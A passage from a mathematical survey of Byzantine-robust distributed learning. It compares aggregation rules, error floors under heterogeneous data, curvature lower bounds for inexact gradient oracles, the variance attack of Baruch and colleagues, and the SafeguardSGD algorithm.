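| Coordinate-wise median | $\alpha\sqrt d/\sqrt n+d/\sqrt{nm}+\sqrt d/n$ | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| Trimmed mean | $\alpha d/\sqrt n+d/\sqrt{nm}$ | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Iterative filtering | $\sqrt{\alpha/n}+\sqrt{d/(nm)}$ | 0.004 | 0.013 |
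| Lower bound for any algorithm | $\alpha/\sqrt n+\sqrt{d/(nm)}$ | 0.002 | 0.011 |

With one parameter, the coordinate-wise rules are better because their error is proportional to $\alpha$ instead of $\sqrt\alpha$. With 100 parameters, filtering's bound is about 8 times smaller than the median's and 15 times smaller than the trimmed mean's, and it is close to the lower bound. The formulas for filtering and the median give equal values at about three parameters, although the ignored constants could easily change that number.

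The comparison at $d=100$ partly reflects how the bounds were proved. The adversary accounts for only 0.01 of the median's 0.11. The other 0.10 comes from the term $d/\sqrt{nm}$, which includes what the net adds to the bound. These are upper bounds, so a real run with the median may do much better.

The median's theorem does not even apply with 100 parameters and 100 workers. It requires

$$\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(1+nmD\hat L)}{m(1-\alpha)}}+\frac{c\,S}{\sqrt n}<\frac12 ,$$

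where $\hat L$ is a smoothness constant, $S$ bounds the skewness and $c$ is about 0.47. With $d=m=100$ the square root alone is larger than 3. Even if $D\hat L$ is only 1, the condition needs more than 10,000 workers for 100 parameters. The skewness can be an obstacle as well. For the regression example the proven bound is $S\le480$, and with that value each worker would need more than 200,000 data points. Filtering has no such condition, so it can tolerate up to a quarter of the workers however large $d$ is.

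Whether $\sqrt\alpha$ is the best possible rate for filtering depends on the assumptions about the data. The lower bound in the table, which scales with $\alpha$ rather than $\sqrt\alpha$, comes from Gaussian data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) assumes only that the covariance of the gradients is bounded. Under that assumption, $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$ is optimal, while the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean have an unavoidable error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha d}$.

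Adding workers does not help much if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. In the one-parameter example, going from 100 workers to 10,000 lowers the median's $\Delta$ only from 0.0021 to 0.0012. Giving each of the original 100 workers 100 times as much data lowers $\Delta$ tenfold.

### When honest workers hold different data

So far, every honest worker has sampled from the same distribution. This is rarely true in federated learning, since people use their phones differently. The natural target is then the average loss of the honest workers, now denoted $F$, and estimating its gradient poses a problem for the server that more data cannot solve.

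Suppose one of ten workers is Byzantine, and nine workers send the gradient 0 while the other sends 10. If the worker that sent 10 is Byzantine, the average over the honest workers is 0. If the Byzantine worker sent 0, the worker that sent 10 is honest but has unusual data, and the average over the honest workers is $10/9$. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. If it returns 0, as it should when all the honest workers agree, it is off by $10/9$ in the second case.

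To measure this effect, researchers describe a rule by a number $\kappa$. The squared error of its output must be at most $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest messages from their mean. In the example, this average is $800/81$ and the squared error is $100/81$, so $\kappa$ has to be at least $1/8$. In general, no rule can have $\kappa$ below $\alpha/(1-2\alpha)$. They measure the heterogeneity of the data by two constants, $G$ and $B$, with

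$$\frac1h\sum_{i\text{ honest}}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F(w)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\nabla F(w)\|^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the number of honest workers and $F_i$ is now the expected loss on worker $i$'s own distribution. $G$ captures disagreement that remains even where the average gradient is zero.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, study workers that estimate their gradients from small random batches, with variance at most $\sigma^2$. They show that after many rounds the average squared gradient norm comes down to order

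$$\frac{\kappa\,(G^2+\sigma^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}\quad\text{without momentum, and}\quad\frac{\kappa\,G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}\quad\text{with it.}$$

With momentum, each honest worker sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. The noise in different batches is independent, so averaging reduces it. If the newest gradient has weight 0.01, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 7% of its original value. Averaging over time doesn't reduce the differences between workers' data, because they are the same in every round. Ruan and colleagues make the remaining noise vanish by shrinking the weight of the newest gradient along with the learning rate.

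They also prove that both floors are tight. For any $\kappa$ with $\kappa B^2<1$, they construct a loss and an aggregation rule for which the error stays at that level. This rule is the worst one with the given $\kappa$, so a specific rule such as the median may do better on some data.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, had already proved the lower bound for $B=0$. Their proof resembles the ten-worker example. They construct two problems with different minima for which an allowed aggregation rule returns the same result, so every method fails on at least one. In terms of the gradient norm the floor is of order $\sqrt\kappa\,G$, and neither more rounds nor less noise lowers it. Noise affects how long training takes. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the floor, the honest workers must each compute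 a number of gradients of order at least

$$L\,(F(w_0)-F^*)\left(\frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}+\frac{\sigma^2}{h\,\varepsilon^4}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The term with $\kappa$ does not shrink as more workers join. With 90 honest workers and $\kappa=1/8$, it is about 11 times as large as the term for ordinary averaging.

The floor also depends heavily on the choice of rule. Shi and colleagues list known values of $\kappa$, which give the following floors for $B=0$, up to a constant.

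| Rule | $\sqrt\kappa\,G$ at $\alpha=0.01$ | $\sqrt\kappa\,G$ at $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $2.0\,G$ | $2.3\,G$ |
| Trimmed mean | $0.25\,G$ | $0.92\,G$ |
| Best possible $\kappa$ | $0.10\,G$ | $0.35\,G$ |

The median's error floor hardly improves as the number of Byzantine workers falls to zero, because the median of unequal honest gradients is not their mean. A server that used the gradient from one random honest worker would have a typical error of $G$, which is smaller than the median's guaranteed error bound. The server can make aggregation rules less sensitive to these differences by first averaging the messages in small random groups (bucketing), or by replacing each message with an average of its nearest neighbours.

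The floor remains when workers compress their messages or the server uses a different optimizer. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches a squared gradient norm of $\kappa G^2$ with compressed momentum, whereas an earlier compressed method reached $(\kappa+\sqrt\kappa)G^2$. At $\kappa=1/8$, this lowers the floor from $0.48\,G^2$ to $0.125\,G^2$.

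Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, analyse Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes each layer's momentum matrix before taking a step. Their bound uses plain distances instead of squared ones. If the newest gradient has weight $a$, momentum reduces the noise term by a factor of order $\sqrt a$, but a floor of

$$\frac{4q\,G_1}{1-4q\,B_1}$$

remains, where $G_1$ and $B_1$ are the counterparts of $G$ and $B$, and $q$ measures the accuracy of the rule. Malinovsky and colleagues note that $q$ cannot in general be below $1/2$, however few workers are Byzantine. The guaranteed floor is therefore at least $2G_1$, and the theorem applies only if $B_1<1/2$.

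### What the floor means for curvature

None of these papers on heterogeneous data gives a guarantee about curvature, but one can be deduced from Yin and colleagues' Theorem 3. Suppose that honest workers compute the exact gradients of their own losses and that $B=0$. The definition of $\kappa$ then says that the server's estimate is within $\sqrt\kappa\,G$ of $\nabla F(w)$ at every $w$, whatever the adversary does. That makes the server a $\Delta$-inexact gradient oracle with $\Delta=\sqrt\kappa\,G$, and no net is needed. If this $\Delta$ is at most 1 and $F$ is smooth enough, ByzantinePGD tolerates downward curvature of order

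$$(\sqrt\kappa\,G)^{2/5}\,d^{1/5},$$

up to constants and logarithms.

With identical data, the tolerance shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$, so 32 times as much data per worker halves it. With heterogeneous data, it stops shrinking at the floor. For $\kappa=1/8$, $G=0.1$ and one parameter, $\Delta$ is 0.035 and the tolerance is about 0.26, ignoring the theorem's large constants. Making the workers' data ten times more similar lowers the tolerance only to about 0.10. Halving the fraction of Byzantine workers from 10% to 5% lowers it by about 15% if the rule has the best possible $\kappa$. The floor limits the guarantee in Theorem 3, but it doesn't prove that no algorithm can do better.

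Filtering can have a lower floor than $\sqrt\kappa\,G$ suggests. The lemma that Yin and colleagues use for filtering holds for any fixed set of honest messages. It gives an error of order $\sqrt\alpha$ times the messages' spread in the direction where they vary most, while $G$ measures their total spread over all directions. If the honest workers differ equally in 100 directions, the spread in each is a tenth of the total, and the floor is about ten times lower. The ten-worker example has only one direction, so filtering doesn't have this advantage there.

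### Why momentum does not supply the same guarantee

The theorems on momentum do not justify using it to remove the batch noise and then applying Theorem 3 with the floor that is left. ByzantinePGD needs an error of at most $\Delta$ in every round, including each step of each escape attempt. But Ruan and colleagues bound the expected squared gradient norm averaged over all rounds, and Malinovsky and colleagues state their non-convex guarantee for a randomly chosen round.

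A small root-mean-square error doesn't rule out rare large errors. An estimate that is off by 1 in one round out of 10,000, and exact otherwise, has a root-mean-square error of only 0.01. If the only guarantee is a root-mean-square error of 0.01 in every round, a bound that covers 1,000 rounds with 99% probability has to allow for an error of about 3.2, which is 316 times the root-mean-square error. For errors with Gaussian tails, a factor of about 5 would be enough. Theorem 3 needs a bound of that stronger type.

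Momentum also goes out of date when the server kicks the parameters. Just after a kick of length $r$, the running average consists mostly of gradients from the old position, which can differ from the new ones by as much as $Lr$. With $\Delta=10^{-6}$ and $d=L=\rho=1$, the prescribed kick is about 0.001 long, so the momentum could be wrong by a thousand times $\Delta$ even with honest workers and no noise. If the workers reset their momentum after each kick, they start again from a single noisy gradient. They could instead average many gradients at the new point before the server takes a step, but reducing the noise tenfold this way takes 100 gradients per step.

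## What accuracy can no gradient-based method beat?

ByzantinePGD may return a point where the loss still has negative curvature of order $\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}$. Part of this tolerance is unavoidable. Proposition 1 of Yin and colleagues shows that for every algorithm whose only information comes from a $\Delta$-inexact gradient oracle, there is a loss on which the output has a gradient norm above $\Delta/2$ and a curvature below $-\sqrt\Delta/2$.

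### A loss the adversary can hide completely

The proof uses a family of one-parameter losses with small ripples,

$$f_s(w)=\Delta^{3/2}\sin(\Delta^{-1/2}w+s),$$

where $\Delta\le1$ and the number $s$ shifts the ripples sideways. The first three derivatives are

$$f_s'=\Delta\cos(\Delta^{-1/2}w+s),\quad f_s''=-\Delta^{1/2}\sin(\Delta^{-1/2}w+s),\quad f_s'''=-\cos(\Delta^{-1/2}w+s).$$

The slope is never steeper than $\Delta$, so the adversary can make the server compute a gradient of zero at every point without exceeding its limit. The second derivative is at most $\sqrt\Delta\le1$ in size and the third is at most 1, so these losses satisfy the usual smoothness conditions with $L=\rho=1$.

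Since every answer is zero regardless of $s$, the algorithm returns the same point $\tilde w$ for every loss in the family. One of these losses has $\Delta^{-1/2}\tilde w+s=\pi/4$, so at $\tilde w$ its gradient has size $\Delta/\sqrt2$ and its curvature is $-\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, which is slightly worse than the proposition claims.

This argument relies on choosing $s$ after the output is fixed, but ByzantinePGD's output is random. Drawing $s$ at random extends the argument to randomized algorithms. The output is then equally likely to fall anywhere on a ripple, and only one sixth of each ripple has both slope at most $\Delta/2$ and curvature at least $-\sqrt\Delta/2$. Every algorithm therefore misses this target with probability at least 5/6 on some loss in the family.

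The exponent 1/2 comes from the limits on the slope and on how fast the curvature can change. If the loss has curvature $-\gamma$ at some point, it stays negatively curved for a distance of at least $\gamma/\rho$ on either side, and over that stretch the slope changes by at least $\gamma^2/\rho$. A slope that stays between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ can change by at most $2\Delta$, so $\gamma\le\sqrt{2\rho\Delta}$. The same bound holds along any line in $d$ dimensions. If the adversary always answers zero, a different landscape could therefore improve the proposition only by a constant factor.

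The limit holds however long the algorithm runs, but it doesn't mean the server ends with a high loss. For $\Delta=0.01$ the ripples are only 0.002 high, so missing the bottom of one raises the loss very little. Ripples 100 times as wide could be 0.2 high with the same slope, but their curvature would be at most 0.001, so every point on them would count as an approximate minimum.

The proposition also doesn't apply if the server has other information, such as robust estimates of the loss or the Hessian. It doesn't show that a minority of workers can always cancel the gradient. The statistical lower bound on $\Delta$ does account for what real workers can do, but it concerns only the gradient. Yin and colleagues write that they don't know whether their curvature guarantees are statistically optimal.

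### The gap at one value of Δ

With one parameter, $\Delta=10^{-6}$ and $L=\rho=1$, the lower bound on the curvature tolerance is $\Delta^{1/2}=0.001$, and ByzantinePGD achieves $\Delta^{2/5}\approx 0.004$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The ratio of about 4 comes from the difference in exponents. It grows slowly as $\Delta$ shrinks, reaching 10 at $\Delta=10^{-10}$.

With a million parameters, the factor $d^{1/5}$ raises ByzantinePGD's tolerance to 0.063. The lower bound stays at 0.001 because it comes from losses with a single parameter. At this $\Delta$, the dimension contributes more to the gap (a factor of 16) than the exponent does, and the theorem's large constants contribute more than either. For the gradient norm, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor.

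### When the errors come from one nearby function

In 2018, Jin and colleagues reached the exponent 1/2 against a weaker adversary. In their model, the server receives exact gradients of a fixed function $f$ whose gradient is within $\Delta$ of $\nabla F$ everywhere. Their algorithm approximates the gradient of a smoothed version of $f$ by averaging the gradients of $f$ at many points $w+z$, where $z$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate.

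Smoothing over a wider area removes more of the error but also blurs $F$. Jin and colleagues show that the Hessian of the smoothed function differs from that of $F$ by at most order

$$\rho\sqrt d\,\sigma+\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the target is a gradient norm of $\varepsilon$ and a curvature of at least $-\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$. The first term then limits $\sigma$ to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(\rho d)}$. With that $\sigma$, the second term is small enough only if $\Delta$ is at most about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$. For a given $\Delta$, the algorithm therefore reaches a gradient norm of order $\sqrt d\,\Delta$ and tolerates curvature of order $d^{1/4}\sqrt{\rho\Delta}$. (Yin and colleagues describe the error in this model by its largest coordinate, but Jin and colleagues' proofs use its Euclidean length, as here.)

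Smoothing can remove a fake minimum like the one created at the saddle of the mountain pass, with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.01$, by adding the V-shaped term $\Delta|w_2|$ to the loss. If the server averages over points with $\sigma=0.2$, the V becomes rounded, and its average slope near the saddle is only about $0.04\,w_2$. Adding the true slope of $-0.1\,w_2$ gives about $-0.06\,w_2$, so descent, which steps against the slope, again leads away from the saddle.

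Byzantine workers can use a different V each time. Suppose the iterate is at $w_2=0.05$ and the server queries a cloud of points around it. The adversary can find the centre of the cloud by averaging the queries, and add 0.005 to the second coordinate of every answer. The true values average −0.005, so the server computes an average of zero and the iterate doesn't move along $w_2$. This works for a cloud of any width, as long as the iterate is within 0.1 of the saddle. If the iterate later moves to −0.05, the adversary subtracts 0.005 instead, even at points where it previously added 0.005. No fixed function has gradients that change in this way, so Jin and colleagues' proof no longer applies.

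### Comparing the answers instead of averaging them

The adversary in this example shifts all the answers by the same amount, so a server can still detect the downward curvature from the differences between them and use it to improve on the exponent 2/5. The following calculation uses the same oracle as Yin and colleagues' paper but does not appear there.

The server can estimate the Hessian's product with a unit vector $u$ by querying the gradients at $w+hu$ and $w-hu$ and dividing their difference by $2h$. The adversary adds an error of at most $\Delta/h$, and the Hessian's variation between the two points adds at most $\rho h/2$. With $h=\sqrt{2\Delta/\rho}$, the total error is at most $\sqrt{2\rho\Delta}$. Repeating this along all $d$ coordinate axes estimates the whole Hessian with error at most $\sqrt{2d\rho\Delta}$.

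The server first runs ordinary descent until the estimated gradient is at most $3\Delta$, then estimates the Hessian. If the lowest estimated curvature is below $-2\sqrt{\rho\Delta}-\sqrt{2d\rho\Delta}$, the true curvature in that direction is below $-2\sqrt{\rho\Delta}$. The server then jumps a distance of $2\sqrt{\Delta/\rho}$ along this direction, forwards or backwards, whichever the estimated gradient favours. The jump lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac23\sqrt{\Delta^3/\rho}$ whatever the adversary does, so the number of jumps is limited. If the estimate is above the threshold, the server stops at a point with

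$$\|\nabla F(w)\|\le4\Delta,\qquad\lambda_{\min}(\nabla^2F(w))\ge-(2+2\sqrt{2d})\sqrt{\rho\Delta}.$$

For a fixed number of parameters, this matches the exponent in Proposition 1. With one parameter, $\rho=1$ and $\Delta=10^{-6}$, the guaranteed curvature is −0.0048, including all constants.

The method scales badly with dimension. Its tolerance grows like $\sqrt d$ instead of ByzantinePGD's $d^{1/5}$, so at $\Delta=10^{-6}$ it has the better order only up to about 100 parameters. Each Hessian estimate also takes $2d$ queries, which is two million rounds of communication for a model with a million parameters. The cap on ByzantinePGD's rounds doesn't increase with $d$.

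### One hidden direction among many

Some dependence on dimension is unavoidable for any algorithm that makes polynomially many queries. Jin and colleagues proved this for a server that receives inexact loss values, where the largest error such an algorithm can tolerate is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon^3/\rho}/d$. An exhaustive grid search can tolerate an error $d$ times larger, but its number of queries grows exponentially with the dimension.

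Gong, Zhang and Li (2022), in *Robustness of Quantum Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization*, extended the result to gradients. They show that finding an $(\varepsilon,\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon})$-second-order stationary point can take at least order $d^{\log d}$ queries when the gradient error exceeds about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$ by a logarithmic factor, and that no number of queries is enough when the error is of order $\varepsilon$. Both limits also apply to quantum computers, which can query many points in superposition. At an error of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$, their quantum algorithm needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ queries, compared with $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ for the best classical method they cite, but it tolerates no more error than that method.

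Jin and colleagues' construction explains where $\sqrt d$ comes from. Suppose the loss curves downwards by $\gamma$ along a single random direction, over a region of radius about $\gamma/\rho$. A query that doesn't use knowledge of this direction usually moves only $1/\sqrt d$ of its length along it. To hide the curvature, the adversary has to cancel a slope of about $\gamma^2/(\rho\sqrt d)$. It can therefore hide curvature up to about

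$$\gamma\approx d^{1/4}\sqrt{\rho\Delta}.$$

For a million parameters, the probability that a given query moves more than 1.4% of the region's radius along the hidden direction is below $10^{-41}$. As long as every query stays within that distance, the answers contain no information about the direction, so using earlier answers to choose later queries doesn't help.

For $\Delta=10^{-6}$, $d=10^6$ and $L=\rho=1$, ignoring logarithmic factors, this raises the lower bound for algorithms with polynomially many queries from 0.001 to $(\Delta\sqrt d)^{1/2}\approx 0.032$. ByzantinePGD achieves $(\Delta\sqrt d)^{2/5}\approx 0.063$, which is only twice as large, so most of the apparent gap in dimension comes from the difficulty of the problem.

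Comparing answers at many random points, instead of along the coordinate axes, could close the rest of the gap. The minimum of the bound $\rho\sqrt d\,\sigma+\Delta/\sigma$ over $\sigma$ is $2d^{1/4}\sqrt{\rho\Delta}$. The second term depends only on the length of the errors, not on whether they come from a function, so a Hessian estimate built this way should also withstand an adaptive adversary. Each estimate would still take at least about $d$ queries.

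Gong and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\varepsilon^{-12/7}$ on the number of queries, for both classical and quantum algorithms. At $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ this is about $2\times10^{10}$ queries, compared with $10^{12}$ for gradient descent's $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate. The bound requires noise above a level that falls like $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, so it applies to problems with very many parameters.

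### Errors the algorithm can reduce

In other areas of optimization, the gradient is inexact because the algorithm computes it approximately. Davis, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2021), in *Escaping strict saddle points of the Moreau envelope in nonsmooth optimization*, study losses with kinks. They replace such a loss by a smooth substitute, the Moreau envelope, whose gradient at each point depends on the solution of a separate convex problem. Solving that problem approximately gives a gradient estimate $G(w)$ with

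$$\|G(w)-\nabla F(w)\|\le a\,\|\nabla F(w)\|+b,$$

where $F$ is now the smooth substitute. The errors don't have to come from a nearby function. With $a=0$ and $b=\Delta$, this is a $\Delta$-inexact oracle, except that the answer at a given point is always the same.

The relative part of the error, $a\|\nabla F(w)\|$, is much less useful to an adversary because it vanishes at a saddle. With $a=0.05$ and $b=0$ on the mountain pass, the adversary can hold the iterate at $w_2=0.05$ only while $w_1$ is larger than about 0.1. A 5% error can't stop descent from shrinking $w_1$, so the iterate soon starts to escape.

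Davis and colleagues' theorem nevertheless needs very accurate gradients. It guarantees finding an $(\varepsilon,\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon})$-second-order stationary point only if $b$ is at most about $\varepsilon^{7/2}/\sqrt d$, ignoring other constants, which is $10^{-7}$ for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and one parameter. The bound is this strict because their method keeps the single short kick of perturbed gradient descent. That kick may move the iterate only a tiny distance along the downward direction, and the gradient errors must not cancel the growth of that displacement.

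Their algorithm can meet this requirement by solving the convex problem more precisely. With two of the three solvers they consider, the extra precision adds only logarithmic factors to the usual $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps. With the third, a subgradient method, the total number of steps rises to about $d/\varepsilon^9$.

The table compares the orders of the curvature tolerance at $\Delta=10^{-6}$, with all other constants set to 1 and logarithms left out.

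| Method or limit | Gradient errors | Order of tolerance | $d=1$ | $d=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByzantinePGD | any, adaptive | $\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}$ | 0.004 | 0.063 |
| Comparisons along the axes | any, adaptive | $\Delta^{1/2}d^{1/2}$ | 0.001 | 1 |
| Jin and colleagues | from a nearby function | $\Delta^{1/2}d^{1/4}$ | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Davis and colleagues, $a=0$ | any, fixed at each point | $\Delta^{1/7}d^{1/14}$ | 0.14 | 0.37 |
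| Lower bound, any number of queries | any | $\Delta^{1/2}$ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Lower bound, polynomially many queries | any | $\Delta^{1/2}d^{1/4}$ | – | 0.032 |

Bilevel optimization, in which one loss depends on the solution of another minimization problem, offers a similar way to reduce the error. *Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2025) uses a substitute loss whose gradient error is inversely proportional to a penalty parameter. The algorithm can set this parameter high enough to make the error as small as the target requires. Adding random perturbations is then enough to escape saddle points in about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ gradient queries. A server with Byzantine workers can't reduce $\Delta$ this way and needs more data or a better aggregation rule.

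Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg (2026), in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization*, draw the same distinction in a survey that includes Byzantine workers among its examples. They conclude that relative errors are often fairly harmless if they are small enough, while absolute errors generally limit the accuracy an algorithm can guarantee. They analyze methods that use loss values and gradients in detail. They also describe models of inexact Hessians but don't comprehensively analyze the methods that use them.

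## Can the same be done with stochastic gradients?

ByzantinePGD needs each worker to compute the gradient over all its data in every round. Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradients, which a worker computes from one data point or a small random batch. A stochastic gradient takes little compute and is correct on average, but it is noisy, and Byzantine workers can pass off false gradients as noise. The server can reduce the noise by having workers average many gradients in each round, or it can keep a record of each worker over many rounds.

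### What an accurate gradient costs

Averaging $b$ gradients divides the noise by $\sqrt b$, so Byzantine workers can deviate less without being detected. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, estimate that a run of $T$ rounds needs batches proportional to $T$, so each worker computes on the order of $T^2$ gradients. For 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 100 million gradients, compared with 10,000 at one per round. This comparison overstates the extra computation when the goal is only a small gradient on a non-convex loss, because accurate gradients also allow longer steps and so fewer rounds.

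Escaping saddle points requires very accurate gradients. ByzantinePGD can return a point with downward curvature of order $(\Delta^2d)^{1/5}$. To lower this to the usual $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the server needs $\Delta\approx\varepsilon^{5/4}/\sqrt d$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 100 parameters, $\Delta$ must be about 0.0003, roughly 30 times smaller than $\varepsilon$. Each worker then has to process 1,000 times as much data per round as it would for $\Delta=\varepsilon$.

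### Hiding in the noise

Small batches take little compute, but they expose the server to the variance attack that *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced. The Byzantine workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values in each coordinate, which they can sometimes do from their own data alone. They then all send the mean plus the same multiple of the standard deviation.

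With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, the adversary's value becomes the median if just two honest workers send more extreme values. Baruch and colleagues calculate that the adversary can therefore shift its value 1.75 standard deviations from the mean. The same calculation using only the 26 honest workers gives about 1.4. Either way, some honest workers send more extreme values, so the Byzantine messages don't look unusual. The attack defeated the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, and with 20% of the workers Byzantine it halved one image classifier's accuracy.

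A better rule for combining a single round's messages cannot solve the problem. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that every method that ignores which worker sent which message keeps an error that no amount of training removes. Their proof compares two cases, shown here for one parameter, a few hundred workers and $\alpha=0.1$.

- Every worker is honest and usually computes the gradient $w$, but one time in 60, at random, it computes $w-7.7$. The average gradient is $w-0.13$, so the minimum is at 0.13.
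- The honest workers always compute exactly $w$, so the minimum is at 0. In each round, some of the Byzantine workers send $w-7.7$, as many as chance would have produced in the other case.

The server receives the same collection of numbers in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. But a server that keeps track of which worker sent each number can tell the two cases apart. Over 1,000 rounds, every worker in the all-honest case sends the odd value about 17 times, while in the other case 90% of the workers never send it.

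### A steady push adds up faster than noise

Suppose honest gradients have standard deviation 1 and a Byzantine worker shifts each of its messages by 0.3. The shift can't be detected from one message. Over $t$ rounds, however, an honest worker's errors partly cancel and add up to about $\sqrt t$, whereas the shifts add up to $0.3t$. Both sums are about 3 after 10 rounds, but after 1,000 rounds the errors add up to about 32 and the shifts to 300.

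The server can detect this difference without knowing the true gradient. All workers compute their gradients at the same parameters, so the true gradients cancel when the server compares one worker's sum with another's. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured both kinds of growth while training a neural network. Growth was roughly $\sqrt t$ for an honest worker and linear for a Byzantine one once it began the variance attack.

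A Byzantine worker can avoid detection by making its shifts cancel over time, but shifts that cancel do less damage. In the mountain pass example, the adversary has to keep pushing against the slope in the same direction for as long as the iterate stays on one side of the saddle.

### SafeguardSGD

Allen-Zhu and colleagues built the SafeguardSGD algorithm on this principle. The server starts by trusting all $m$ workers and divides the run into short windows of $T_0$ rounds and long windows of $T_1$ rounds. In each round, the server does the following.

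1. It sends out the current parameters and receives a stochastic gradient from every trusted worker.
2. For each worker $i$ it updates two running sums, $B_i$ since the start of the current short window and $A_i$ since the start of the current long one. It divides each gradient by the number of trusted workers before adding it.
3. It looks for a median-like worker, one whose sum $A_i$ lies within a threshold of the sums of more than $m/2$ workers. It does the same for the sums $B_i$, with a smaller threshold.
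4. It permanently removes every worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold away from the median-like one, in either window.
5. It averages this round's gradients from the workers it trusted at the start of the round, adds a random Gaussian vector, and steps against the result.

The theory assumes that an honest gradient is never more than 1 away from the true one. With high probability, each honest worker's sum over a window of $T$ rounds then stays within $4\sqrt{TC}/m$ of the sum of the true gradients, where $C$ is a logarithmic factor. Two honest sums are at most twice that far apart, so the threshold is $8\sqrt{TC}/m$. (The theorem's statement omits the factor $1/m$, but the proof uses it.) The median-like worker may be Byzantine, but more than half of the workers are within the threshold of it, including at least one honest worker. Its sum is therefore within $12\sqrt{TC}/m$ of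 the true sum and within $16\sqrt{TC}/m$ of every honest worker's sum, so the server never removes an honest worker.

A surviving Byzantine worker's sum can differ from the true sum by at most about $28\sqrt{TC}/m$. The $\alpha m$ Byzantine workers can therefore shift the server's average by about $28\alpha\sqrt{C/T}$ per round over the window. This shift shrinks as the window gets longer, whereas a rule based on a single round allows the same shift however long training runs.

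### The guarantee

Theorem 2.3 of Allen-Zhu and colleagues covers any $\alpha<1/2$ and sets $L=\rho=1$. Up to logarithms, SafeguardSGD runs for

$$T\approx\Bigl(\alpha^2+\frac1m\Bigr)\frac{d\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

rounds. With high probability, a constant fraction of the points it visits then satisfy

$$\|\nabla F(w_t)\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda_{\min}(\nabla^2F(w_t))\ge-\sqrt\varepsilon .$$

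The proof guarantees that at least 27% of the visited points are good, but the algorithm doesn't identify which ones, whereas ByzantinePGD returns a specific good point. A server that picks a visited point at random is guaranteed only a 27% chance of getting a good one, and would need further robust estimates to check it.

For $\alpha=0.1$ and $m=100$, the factor $\alpha^2+1/m$ is $0.01+0.01=0.02$. It would be 0.01 if all 100 workers were honest, so the Byzantine workers double the number of rounds. The factor would be 1 for a single honest worker training alone, so the group is still 50 times faster than one machine.

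| $\alpha$ | $\alpha^2+1/m$ with 100 workers | with 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0101 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The two terms are equal at $\alpha=1/\sqrt m$. The random error of an average over $m$ workers is about $1/\sqrt m$, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the workers, acting together, can shift that average by about $\alpha$. With fewer than $\sqrt m$ Byzantine workers, the random error is larger than the shift, and the number of rounds is of the same order as in the best result Allen-Zhu and colleagues knew of for honest workers under the same assumptions. Above that number, adding workers helps little. At $\alpha=0.1$, a hundredfold increase in workers only halves the number of rounds.

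SafeguardSGD can reach an arbitrarily small tolerance $\varepsilon$ if it runs long enough. ByzantinePGD cannot, because its workers reuse the same data and $\Delta$ never shrinks. In SafeguardSGD, the gradients have fresh noise in every round, so the noise averages out and Byzantine workers find it increasingly hard to disguise malicious gradients as noisy ones.

### Why the loss falls

Let $g_t$ be the true gradient in round $t$ and $e_t$ the error of the trusted workers' average. Ignoring the added Gaussian noise, $T$ steps lower the loss by about

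$$\eta\sum_t\|g_t\|^2+\eta\sum_t g_t^\top e_t .$$

If the noise is honest, the second sum is small because the noise points in random directions. But Byzantine workers can choose $e_t$ to oppose $g_t$ in every round, and the server cannot test for this directly because it doesn't know $g_t$.

If the gradient were the same vector $g$ throughout a window, the second sum would be $g$ times the total error. Up to logarithmic factors, the safeguard keeps the total error below $\sqrt{cT}$, where $c=\alpha^2+1/m$, so the adversary can cancel at most $\eta\|g\|\sqrt{cT}$ of a decrease of $\eta T\|g\|^2$. The loss therefore falls as long as $\|g\|^2$ is larger than about $c/T$.

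The gradient does change, partly because earlier errors have moved the parameters. To see the effect, Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest imagining that the Hessian is the identity. The adversary then gains from products of errors in different rounds, but

$$2\sum_{k<t}e_k^\top e_t=\Bigl\|\sum_t e_t\Bigr\|^2-\sum_t\|e_t\|^2 ,$$

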